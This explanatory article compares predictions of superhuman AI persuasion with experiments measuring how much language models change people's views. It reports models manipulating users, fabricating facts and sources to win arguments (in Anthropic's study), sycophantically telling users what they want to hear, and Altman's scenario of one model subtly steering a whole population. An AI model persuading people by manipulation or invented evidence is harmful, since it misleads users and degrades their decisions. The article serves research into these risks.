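# Predictions of superhuman AI persuasion compared with measured persuasive ability

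## What persuasive ability is and how it is measured

In October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (reported in Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Researchers have since run experiments with tens of thousands of people to measure how well large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) change minds. Comparing their results with Altman's prediction requires care, because neither "persuasion" nor "superhuman" has one agreed meaning and the same result can look large or small depending on the unit of measurement.

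### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Influence is the broadest term and covers any way of changing what someone believes or does. A robber with a gun influences his victim, but few people would call that persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes persuasion from coercion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. People can also manipulate others without planting false beliefs, for example by playing on a friend's guilt to get a favour.

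Definitions of persuasion vary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the word for rational persuasion, where people get reasons they can inspect and reject. Jones and Bergen (2024), in their research review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer a wider sense that includes manipulation, mainly because a person or an AI system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest and manipulative tactics, and there may be no clear line between them. Choosing only the true facts that favour one side, for example, falls somewhere in between. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who uses both kinds of tactic, citing proven health benefits and also shaming the client about their body.

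These words are also hard to apply to software. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), scholars broadly agree that deception involves an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, but they dispute whether an LLM has intentions or beliefs at all. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader. Jones and Bergen count any output that induces false beliefs as deception, including accidental errors, and reserve "strategic deception" for systems that mislead selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it. They concede that their definition of deception is broader than the ordinary one.

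The experiments mostly measure persuasion in the wide sense. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, are unusual in measuring how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They call the change "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative" because honest arguments may have produced some of it. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change, so the size of a persuasive effect does not show whether the model manipulated people.

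### The standard experiment

Most studies follow the same basic design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a typical large example, with 76,977 British participants across its experiments.

1. Each participant reads a statement, such as a position on a question of government policy, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
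2. A computer assigns participants at random to a persuasion group or a control group. People in the persuasion group read a message or hold a conversation that argues for the statement. People in the control group do something that should not affect their view of it.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the persuasion group's average.

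In symbols:

effect = (mean final rating, persuasion group) − (mean final rating, control group)

Researchers report the effect in percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the persuasion. Researchers can also use the first rating to correct for any chance imbalance between the groups, which makes the estimate more precise.

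The control group matters because some people will change their answer when asked the same question twice within half an hour, for reasons unrelated to the argument. A simple before-and-after comparison would count those changes as persuasion.

What the control group does also matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already leaned towards one side. An effect of 5 pp is harder to achieve over slanted cards than over a neutral chat, but a headline figure would not show the difference.

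Researchers compare AI with people by adding another group of participants, who talk to a human persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

### One result in three units

In an invented example, three groups of 1,000 people rate a proposal. In each group, the average rating starts at 40, and 600 people start as opponents, with ratings below 50.

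| Group (invented figures) | Mean before | Mean after | Effect against control | Opponents who end up in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 42 | none | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Human persuader | 40 | 47 | 5 pp | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| AI persuader | 40 | 52 | 10 pp | 180 of 600 (30%) |

The AI's effect, measured as a shift in agreement, is 10 percentage points. This is the 12-point rise in the AI's group minus the 2-point rise in the control group, which received no persuasion.

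The share of opponents converted is 30%. This sounds far more dramatic than 10 points on a scale, and it includes the 10% who would have crossed over anyway. Conversion also depends heavily on where people start. Someone who moves from 48 to 53 counts as a convert, but someone who moves from 10 to 40 does not, despite moving six times as far.

An AI that shifts people twice as much as the human baseline can be described as "twice as persuasive" or "100% more persuasive". These ratios don't show the size of either effect. They would be the same if the AI shifted people by only 1 percentage point and the human by 0.5.

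Published results show the same spread. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model. They also report this difference as the conversation being 41% more persuasive. In the 2026 study, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers and raised about 15 pence more per person. Both figures are correct, but the ratio is less certain because the fundraisers' own effect was small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an even more uncertain one. Differences in percentage points are safer for comparing studies, with ratios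 as a supplement.

Effects measured in percentage points depend partly on participants' initial views. People who already agree with a statement have little room to move further toward agreement, so a sample made up mostly of opponents will tend to produce larger effects than one made up mostly of supporters.

### Four readings of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" has a fairly clear meaning in chess, where it describes a program that beats the world champion. Persuasion has no world champion or agreed rules, and Altman's prediction has at least four possible readings.

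The weakest reading of "superhuman persuasion" is that AI persuades better than an ordinary person. Researchers usually test this by comparing AI with crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online. Outperforming ordinary people matters in practice because they do much of the arguing on the internet, but it is a weak standard for calling AI superhuman.

A more demanding definition of superhuman persuasion is that AI persuades better than a trained professional, such as a political canvasser or a competitive debater. The result then depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. A canvasser who relies on reading faces on doorsteps loses some of that skill when typing to a stranger. Preparation also matters, as does pay, because an expert with nothing at stake may not try very hard.

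"Superhuman" can also mean what it does in chess, that AI beats the best humans at what they do best. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) ranks persuasive ability in tiers, with Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at the human peak for diplomacy and Bill Clinton at the peak for in-person political conversation. Experimenters cannot easily recruit such people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited world-champion debaters, but they note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

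The most extreme reading is that AI could convince almost anyone of almost anything, which is close to the top level of OpenAI's former risk scale for persuasion. Unlike the other three readings, this one sets an absolute standard, so a comparison with humans cannot settle whether a system meets it. A system could be more persuasive than every human alive and still fail with most of its audience. In the 2026 study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI clearly outperformed the humans, but about half of the opponents still did not come to support the position, on ordinary policy questions that the debaters had picked as promising ones to argue.

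Whether Altman's prediction was right depends on how one reads it and how broadly one defines persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and influencing whole populations, and guesses that by this broad definition current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional. That guess is compatible with AI beating professionals in a typed conversation about a single policy.

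### Ability and influence

All of the measurements so far concern one encounter. Total influence also depends on how many people have such an encounter (exposure) and on how much of the effect lasts (durability). As a rough approximation:

influence ≈ effect per encounter × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot shifts agreement by 10 pp among the 1% of a population it reaches, while a leaflet shifts it by 1 pp among the 50% it reaches. If the effects last equally long, the chatbot moves average opinion by 0.1 pp and the leaflet by 0.5 pp, so the leaflet has five times the influence even though it is less persuasive to each person it reaches.

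AI currently seems weakest at reaching people. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting people's attention is harder. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the participants were taking part in a paid survey. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen and colleagues used simulations to estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with an LLM and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. They nonetheless judged that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because campaigns could scale up traditional methods much more easily. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

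Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues followed up with participants after one month and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The 2026 study followed up after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Little is known about how quickly the effect fades between these follow-up times, or whether repeated conversations would renew it.

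### How much human campaigns persuade

The effects of political advertising help show whether a shift of 10 pp is large. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks, representative samples of Americans watched one or two campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as the control. They then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote.

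On average, an advertisement moved the candidate's rating by 0.05 of a scale point in the intended direction, or a little over 1 pp on a 0–100 scale. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 pp, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small for attack and promotional advertisements, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Estimates from single experiments were much noisier than the average. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, a later list of minor corrections, gives the largest positive estimate from any one week as 0.43 of a scale point. If only that week's result had been published, advertising would have looked nearly nine times as powerful as it did over the whole series. Any single small study of AI persuasion could mislead in the same way.

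An earlier review by Kalla and Broockman, quoted in Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), also concluded that political messages across many channels have close to no persuasive effect in general elections, and that any early persuasion decays by election day. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck point out that small effects could still decide a close race, especially if they add up. Their study measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands.

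The effects of AI conversations are around ten times as large as this yardstick, but most of that gap probably has little to do with AI. In the 2026 study, ordinary crowd workers paid £12 an hour moved people by 4.7 pp, roughly four times the effect of a presidential campaign's advertisement. Their task was easier than an advertiser's because they argued about a policy question instead of a famous candidate and had a stranger's full attention for several minutes. Advertising is a useful guide to what campaigns normally achieve, but a test of "superhuman" persuasion has to give humans the same listener, topic and time as the AI.

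## The predictions and the reasoning behind them

### Altman's post

Altman posted his prediction, a single sentence, on social media on 25 October 2023. The copy in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views. He expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it became superhuman at general intelligence, meaning better than people at almost every kind of mental work. He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". He gave no date, no measure of persuasion and no group of humans to compare AI with. As Lee noted, he also didn't explain the strange outcomes.

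Persuasion is a kind of mental work, so an AI that beat people at almost everything would presumably beat them at persuasion too. It would be odd for superhuman persuasion to arrive later than such an AI. Altman's prediction is more likely to be wrong about how much earlier it arrives, and he did not say whether "well before" meant six months or ten years.

People disagreed immediately about whether the prediction had already come true. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for simulating responses to threats, told Lee that some AI was already that persuasive. Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, thought a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human, with "nothing superhuman about it". Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, expected more of what digital advertising already does, where software learns which messages work, how often and when. None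 of the three named a test that could have settled it.

### Earlier arguments for persuasive AI

Altman gave no reasons in his post, but several researchers had already published some. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, imagined a family of products, most of which already existed in a weak form. Some would identify which propaganda works on which audience, and others would choose the news people see. Chatbots could attract millions of daily users, and their owners could then retrain them to promote a government or an ideology. A "coach" would follow a conversation and advise a human persuader what to say next, so it could be useful even if it was too clumsy to hold a conversation itself.

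Kokotajlo expected these tools early mainly because they depend on AI and on the analysis of very large datasets, and both were advancing rapidly. Persuasion does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, so he thought the tools could improve well before AGI arrived. He also thought persuasion had a lot of room for improvement, because some tactics work only after more practice than any human gets. In his invented example, software has learned from millions of conversations that a certain challenge flusters people from a certain background. It makes the challenge, offers some sympathy and changes the subject. A week later, half of those people accept a conclusion that only 10% would otherwise have accepted.

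Kokotajlo thought progress would probably be gradual and slow, and that defences would improve too. He did not expect mind control, but he thought modest gains, such as a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed, could still matter a great deal. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would turn out to be a more important problem than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

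Barnes (2021) gave the clearest argument about timing in *Risks from AI persuasion*. She found it plausible that persuasive AI would become a significant force in society several years before AGI, because persuasion should be easier to learn than long-horizon strategic planning, the ability to make plans across different fields of activity over several months. An AI that learns by trial and error would find such planning hard to learn because each attempt takes so long, whereas a persuasive conversation takes minutes or hours. Even if developers rewarded the AI according to what people believed several days later, persuasion would be much easier to learn than acting in the world over days to years. The AI could also imitate skilled humans, and the attitude someone expresses during the conversation gives a quick if imperfect sign of success.

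Unlike Altman, Barnes spelled out what she meant. She described three systems:

- **Highly competent persuasion.** A person talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, having heard in advance that it may lie and show them fake videos. There is about a 50% chance that they then trust it more than any other source of information, at least for the next few days.
- **A companion bot.** After some months, there is about a 50% chance that the user has an emotional bond with the AI, which affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.
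- **An assistant bot.** There is about a 50% chance that the user prefers its advice to that of friends on questions they can't check, and lets it filter much of the information they receive.

The companion and the assistant gain their influence through a long relationship, and neither has to win an argument. Most experiments measure the effect of a short conversation about a policy, so they provide little evidence about whether either kind of influence is possible.

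*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), published seven months before Altman's post, compared AI and human persuaders. An AI can draft many replies and choose the most promising one, as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. It does not get tired or lose patience with people others find exhausting. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them every few months, while an AI could check in as often as works best and adjust its approach using what it learned from every other patient.

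Burtell and Woodside also saw several disadvantages. An AI can't use body language to win trust, and it has no experience of its own to draw on when, for example, it reviews a restaurant. People may distrust a new technology, especially if they distrust the company or government that controls it, although the two noted that some people might trust machines more than humans. Most of the advantages on their list concern stamina and cost. Such a system could influence someone through a year of daily contact even if a good human persuader could have made every argument it used.

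### How well the case for early persuasion holds up

These writings suggest four reasons, some much better than others, why superhuman persuasion might come early. Language models learn from a lot of persuasive text, developers train them to win human approval, trials on real people are cheap, and human persuaders are easy to surpass.

Language models learn by predicting text, including the internet's vast amounts of advertising, preaching and political argument. Barnes guessed that persuading most people is largely a matter of standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and faking sympathy and group loyalty, which a model can imitate without much careful reasoning. But the text seldom shows whether it changed anyone's mind, so imitation alone should make a model roughly as persuasive as a human, with no obvious reason for it to become more so.

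Choosing the best of many drafts could take a model further, but only if it can tell which draft will work. Suppose, in an invented example, that the true effects of different drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so that about two-thirds of drafts fall within 1 point of the average. A perfect judge who picks the best of 16 drafts will gain about 1.8 points over a typical draft. An imperfect judge gains proportionally less:

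expected gain ≈ r × 1.8 pp

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the drafts' true effects, where 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means guessing. If r is 0.3, the gain is only about 0.5 points, so producing many drafts helps much less when the judge can't reliably pick the best one.

Training on human approval seems to support the argument only in part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Barnes warned that naive use of customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe, which is close to the opposite of changing their minds. Although the training itself rewards agreement, it might make a chatbot likeable and trusted, which would help if the chatbot later tried to persuade people.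 RLHF can also reward accuracy. Burtell and Woodside cite results in which it raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from about 29% to 59%.

A stronger argument is that an AI could cheaply get more practice at persuasion than any human gets. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, with people earning $20 an hour to talk to the AI and then report their opinions.

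Researchers would learn very little from each conversation, however, because people's answers vary for so many other reasons. If individual changes in agreement have a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumption for illustration), researchers need about 12,500 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two versions of a persuader. The whole $100 million would pay for about 2,400 such comparisons. A good learning algorithm would use the data more efficiently, but the data would be just as noisy. Barnes also pointed out that what people say right after a conversation may not be what they really believe or what they will act on later. Follow-up surveys help with this, but they make feedback slower.

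Persuasion differs from games and mathematics, where a computer can check a move or a proof without asking a human. Programs have become superhuman at the board game Go by playing against themselves. Burtell and Woodside describe what happened when researchers tried this with Diplomacy, a strategy game of shifting alliances. A program that learned only from playing itself exceeded human performance in a two-player version, but did extremely badly in a version without communication when its opponents were bots that had learned from human play. An AI that practises persuasion on copies of itself may likewise get very good at persuading those copies but not humans. Cicero, a later Diplomacy program from Meta that could talk to other players and predict their intentions, came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people.

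The best-supported claim is that human persuaders are easy to surpass. Presidential campaigns employ professionals, yet their advertisements move a candidate's rating by only about 1 point in 100. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI reliably more persuasive than the experts across 18,978 conversations.

Small effects may mean that the persuaders are weak or that the listeners are hard to persuade. Barnes gave an evolutionary reason to suspect the latter. Our ancestors probably benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so easy ways to manipulate people should be rare. If she is right, AI might surpass the best human persuaders only by a small margin.

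The bar for superhuman persuasion also depends on which humans AI is compared with. Barnes treated what the most charismatic people could achieve, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower bound on what is possible, and she expected even that bound to be quite high. A debater who types to a stranger for 15 minutes sets a much lower bar.

Even if all of this favours AI, it shows only that persuasion could come early. Altman's prediction that it will come "well before" general intelligence also depends on general intelligence taking much longer. Barnes acknowledged that if persuasive AI arrived within five to ten years, much more powerful AI might follow so soon that persuasion would not be very important by itself.

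### The sceptics of 2023

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) addressed a broader fear, that generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images) would make misinformation more plentiful, higher in quality and more personalised. They considered these worries overblown. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises several of their reasons. Better quality does not always help people who spread misinformation, because a polished message may seem less authentic. Generative AI can write a different message for every voter, but it leaves the systems for targeting and delivering those messages largely unchanged. Personalised messages also have little effect on most recipients, who don't pay attention to them. Nobody had yet shown that generative AI would make content more persuasive.

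The attention argument is the strongest of these. It also answers the worry about quantity, because people don't get more time to read when they are sent a thousand times as many messages. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay took the same sceptical view of AI's effect on elections and suggested worrying more about humans than about AI systems.

Evidence from political science supports the sceptics, including the campaign experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck and the stability of people's political loyalties. Barnes, who took the threat from persuasive AI seriously, reported that about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. She would expect more people to change their minds if a short message could reliably persuade them. In the studies she looked at, propaganda and misinformation shifted vote share by perhaps 1 to 2 percentage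 points, although often through only minutes of television a week. She also mentioned that MKUltra, the CIA's secret Cold War research into mind control, had little success, though she doubted that the CIA had run it very well.

Barnes replied that campaigns get small results partly because personal attention is expensive. They can't pay a charming canvasser to spend every evening with every voter. Friends and partners do spend that much time with people, and she thought they probably had far more influence, though good data was hard to find. AI could make such attention cheap, so the effects of leaflets and television advertisements may be a poor guide to the influence of an AI companion that someone talks to every day.

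Findings from brief campaigns cannot settle that disagreement, but the reply is incomplete because AI saves the persuader's time while listeners still have to give theirs. Barnes's scenario works best for AI that people already want to use for company or help, so the owner of a popular assistant is a more plausible mass persuader than a political campaign.

Much of the sceptics' case is compatible with Altman's prediction. They mostly argued that generative AI would have little influence on what the public believes, while he predicted that AI would have superhuman persuasive ability. The two sides do disagree about whether AI would produce more persuasive content at all. On that question, the sceptics said evidence was lacking, and experiments could supply it.

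### Altman's later worry about accidental persuasion

Two years after his post, Altman described a different danger in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on 17 October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He divided most AI safety thinkers into those who fear that bad people will use AI to cause great harm and those who fear that a misaligned AI will deliberately take over the world. Altman found it scarier that AI models might take over by accident. He worried that if the whole world talks to one model, and that model keeps learning from the world, "it just subtly convinces you of something" without intending to.

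He distinguished this from chatbots that encourage delusions in people who are already close to losing touch with reality. He called that problem very small but real, and thought OpenAI could deal with the clear cases. He still remembered hearing a warning that people who think propaganda doesn't work on them just haven't seen the right propaganda yet.

Accidental persuasion depends much more on how many people use the same model than on the model's skill, which need not be superhuman. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that 10% of the world used ChatGPT each week, and guessed that perhaps 30% would a year later. Human persuaders push in different directions and partly cancel each other out, but a model with the same slight bias in every conversation pushes all its users the same way, so shifts too small for any user to notice could add up across a population.

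In at least one well-known case, a model persuaded someone by accident. Burtell and Woodside report that Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never intended. But Lemoine was one person, and Altman's scenario involves a whole population drifting in one direction. Barnes's warning about customer feedback even suggests the opposite, because a model that tells each person what they want to hear would push people towards the views they already hold, and so further apart. Altman's scenario would require a bias that persists despite the model's tendency to agree with its users.

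Trust matters too. Altman thought people trusted other people far more than AI, even when they shouldn't, and gave the example of patients who want a human doctor although the AI doctor is better. But he also said on Conversations with Tyler that users had consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from any big technology company.

Cowen was less worried. Speaking as a professor, he said, "I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually." Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right. A lecturer's experience is some evidence against sudden changes of mind, but weaker evidence against a slow drift in views over years of daily AI use, which neither the students nor the lecturer would be likely to notice.

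### Forecasts with numbers

Barnes estimated the chance that each of her three systems would become possible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, given about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in AI. She gave 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% each for the companion and the assistant. She called the numbers "very made-up" and expected them to change a lot with more thought.

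These probabilities are surprisingly low for someone arguing that persuasion might come first. Altman expected superhuman persuasion to come well before superhuman general intelligence, while Barnes thought each of her systems would probably not come even a year before strategic planning. But their standards differ. An AI can persuade better than humans without getting half of all users to trust it above every other source, so someone could accept Barnes's 15% and still agree with Altman.

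Barnes's forecasts are still unresolved. As a rough marker of the planning ability she had in mind, she suggested an AI that could automate 90% of a chief executive's job. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025 that an AI would clearly run OpenAI better than he could "someday", which implies he did not think one could yet. Barnes's forecasts will be hard to score because they concern what would be possible with $100 million of effort. If nobody makes that effort, the absence of a highly persuasive AI will not prove her wrong.

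In 2021, Barnes thought that conversational AI and realistic avatars would probably be well developed in five years and very hard to tell from the real thing in ten. Her central scenario for 2031 included AI personas that a large part of the population would find as funny and charismatic as some of the best humans. In her pessimistic scenario for 2026, 30% of young single people regularly interacted with an AI companion. She gave no probabilities for these scenarios, so they illustrate how events might unfold and cannot be scored as forecasts.

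The prediction website Metaculus hosted a narrower question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, on whether OpenAI would report a persuasion score of "High" or above by the end of 2025. High was the second-highest of four levels on OpenAI's risk scale, and the question concerned the score before OpenAI applied any safeguards. In January 2025, eight forecasters gave a 40% chance of such a score. A Harvard student group on AI safety put the same question to forecasters the next month. Ten people took part, and their combined forecast was 41%, with a range from 27.5% to 80%.

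With so few forecasters and such a wide range, the two figures mainly show that nobody was confident. The answer also depended on what OpenAI chose to report. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, eight months before the deadline, which ended the routine assessments that could have produced a "yes". The lack of a High score after that date is therefore not evidence that the models would have scored below High.

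## Experiments with single written messages

The earliest tests of AI's persuasive ability used static messages, single texts that the reader can't reply to. Almost all of them used models released between 2020 and 2024, so the results come from systems several generations older than those of 2026. The format is easy to study because researchers can show a few hundred saved texts to thousands of people without running a live chatbot. It also resembles campaign posts, emails and leaflets.

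### AI against ordinary writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022, almost a year before Altman's post. The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The preprint came out in 2023 and the journal version in 2025, when both models were long out of date.

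The first experiment tested messages about a ban on smoking in public places. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages, and people recruited online wrote another 50 from the same instructions, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. Another 300 people each read five of GPT-3's messages and picked the one they thought most persuasive. Participants in the experiment then read one message each, while a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing. The second experiment repeated this procedure for a ban on assault weapons.

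| Message | Effect on support for a smoking ban | Effect on support for an assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 3.6 pp | 1.8 pp |
| Written by an ordinary person | 3.4 pp | 2.4 pp |
| Written by AI, chosen by a person from five | 5.0 pp | 2.4 pp |

All of these effects are clearly above zero, but none of the differences between the rows is statistically significant. A third experiment tested only AI messages, on four other policies including a carbon tax, and found an effect of 3.2 percentage points.

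Finding no significant difference is a weaker result than finding that AI and people are equally persuasive. For the smoking ban, the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI being 1.6 percentage points less persuasive than people to 2.1 points more. The experiment could have missed a gap more than half as large as the persuasive effect itself.

In the second experiment, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Bai and colleagues found that readers rated the AI messages' authors as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human authors as more unique and better at telling stories. The AI messages hardly ever used the word "I". Despite these differences in style, the AI and human messages seem to have changed readers' views by about the same amount.

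Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with foreign propagandists. They showed Americans either the propagandists' news articles or GPT-3's articles on the same claims, and measured how much readers agreed with the propaganda. They found that GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and that when people also edited the instructions and selected from the output, the AI articles were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda. That second result reflects the combined work of people and AI. It also shows little about how AI compares with the best human writers, since prolific propagandists aren't necessarily persuasive.

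In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. They chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm opinions, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote one claim for and one against each. Five of Anthropic's Claude models and a group of ordinary people, who competed for a bonus, wrote arguments of about 250 words. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The study had 3,832 participants, including the human writers.

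The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over those written by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, was not statistically significant. Each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, among both the small, cheap models and the large ones.

As a control, Durmus and colleagues had people read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, instead of using an ordinary control group. Opinions on these facts barely changed. But people's views on a topic like the ethics of space exploration may well drift regardless of what they read, and a control based on settled facts would not capture that drift. The measured shifts could therefore be somewhat too large. This is less of a problem for the comparison between Claude and humans, since drift would affect both.

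Each Claude score averages the results of four sets of instructions. The set that worked best overall allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Anthropic placed no constraints on the human writers' style, but did not invite them to make things up either. Claude's near-parity with the human writers in this experiment is therefore partly due to fabrication, although the averaging also pulled its score below what its best instructions achieved.

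### GPT-4 against political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants, a harder baseline than ordinary writers. The data were collected in late 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. The consultants and GPT-4 wrote messages of under 200 words for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good answer to illegal immigration. The readers were 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans.

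The researchers mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 would persuade better if it wrote as a Democrat to Democrats and as a Republican to Republicans. On average it did not. Readers recognised which party it was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been poor.

Without role-play, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 percentage points when arguing for the claims and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. This lead came entirely from right-wing positions, and was 6.3 points for messages against vaccine mandates. On left-wing positions, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well.

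All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers struggled to recruit conservatives. The researchers checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-wing messages and found them just as long as the left-wing ones. But length is a crude measure of effort, and people may argue badly for things they don't believe, so conservative consultants might have written better right-wing messages. The fairest comparison is the left-wing messages, where GPT-4 matched professionals arguing for their own side. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues note that even for these messages, the consultants were working in an unfamiliar format, and that in their normal jobs they might spend weeks on a message with a team.

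By this time readers had become more suspicious that messages were written by AI, but no better at telling AI messages from human ones. More than 22% of those who read GPT-4's messages thought an AI had written them, as did 25% of those who read only human messages.

### Model size and the argument for a ceiling

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested how AI's persuasiveness changes with model size. The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 Americans and 24 models. Model size usually means the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Twenty-two of the models had publicly available parameters, ranging in number from 70 million to 72 billion, and the researchers gave all 22 the same brief training in following instructions. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo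 and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret. Each model wrote three messages on each of ten policy questions.

Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of size:

effect ≈ 5.77 pp + 1.26 pp × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

Here 37.9 billion is the average size in the sample, and a model of that size moved readers by 5.77 pp. The formula implies that every doubling adds about 0.9 pp and every tenfold increase about 2.9 pp. Returns to each added parameter therefore diminish, since the same 0.9 pp gain takes 7 billion more parameters for a model with 7 billion and 300 billion more for a model with 300 billion.

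In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. None of the 24 models tested significantly beat the human baseline, which consisted of ten messages that had persuaded people in an earlier study.

A logarithm keeps rising forever, however slowly, so the formula by itself gives no ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues had two further arguments for one.

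The researchers first tried several other curves on the same data. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which levels off. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, ten times the size they assumed for the largest models, it predicts a gain of less than 1 pp, and for one with 30 trillion, a gain of 1.25 pp. But a power law, which doesn't level off, predicts that larger models could gain as much as 5 pp. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and the power law fits only slightly worse. When the researchers used each curve to predict the result for a model they had left out, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.51 for the power law.

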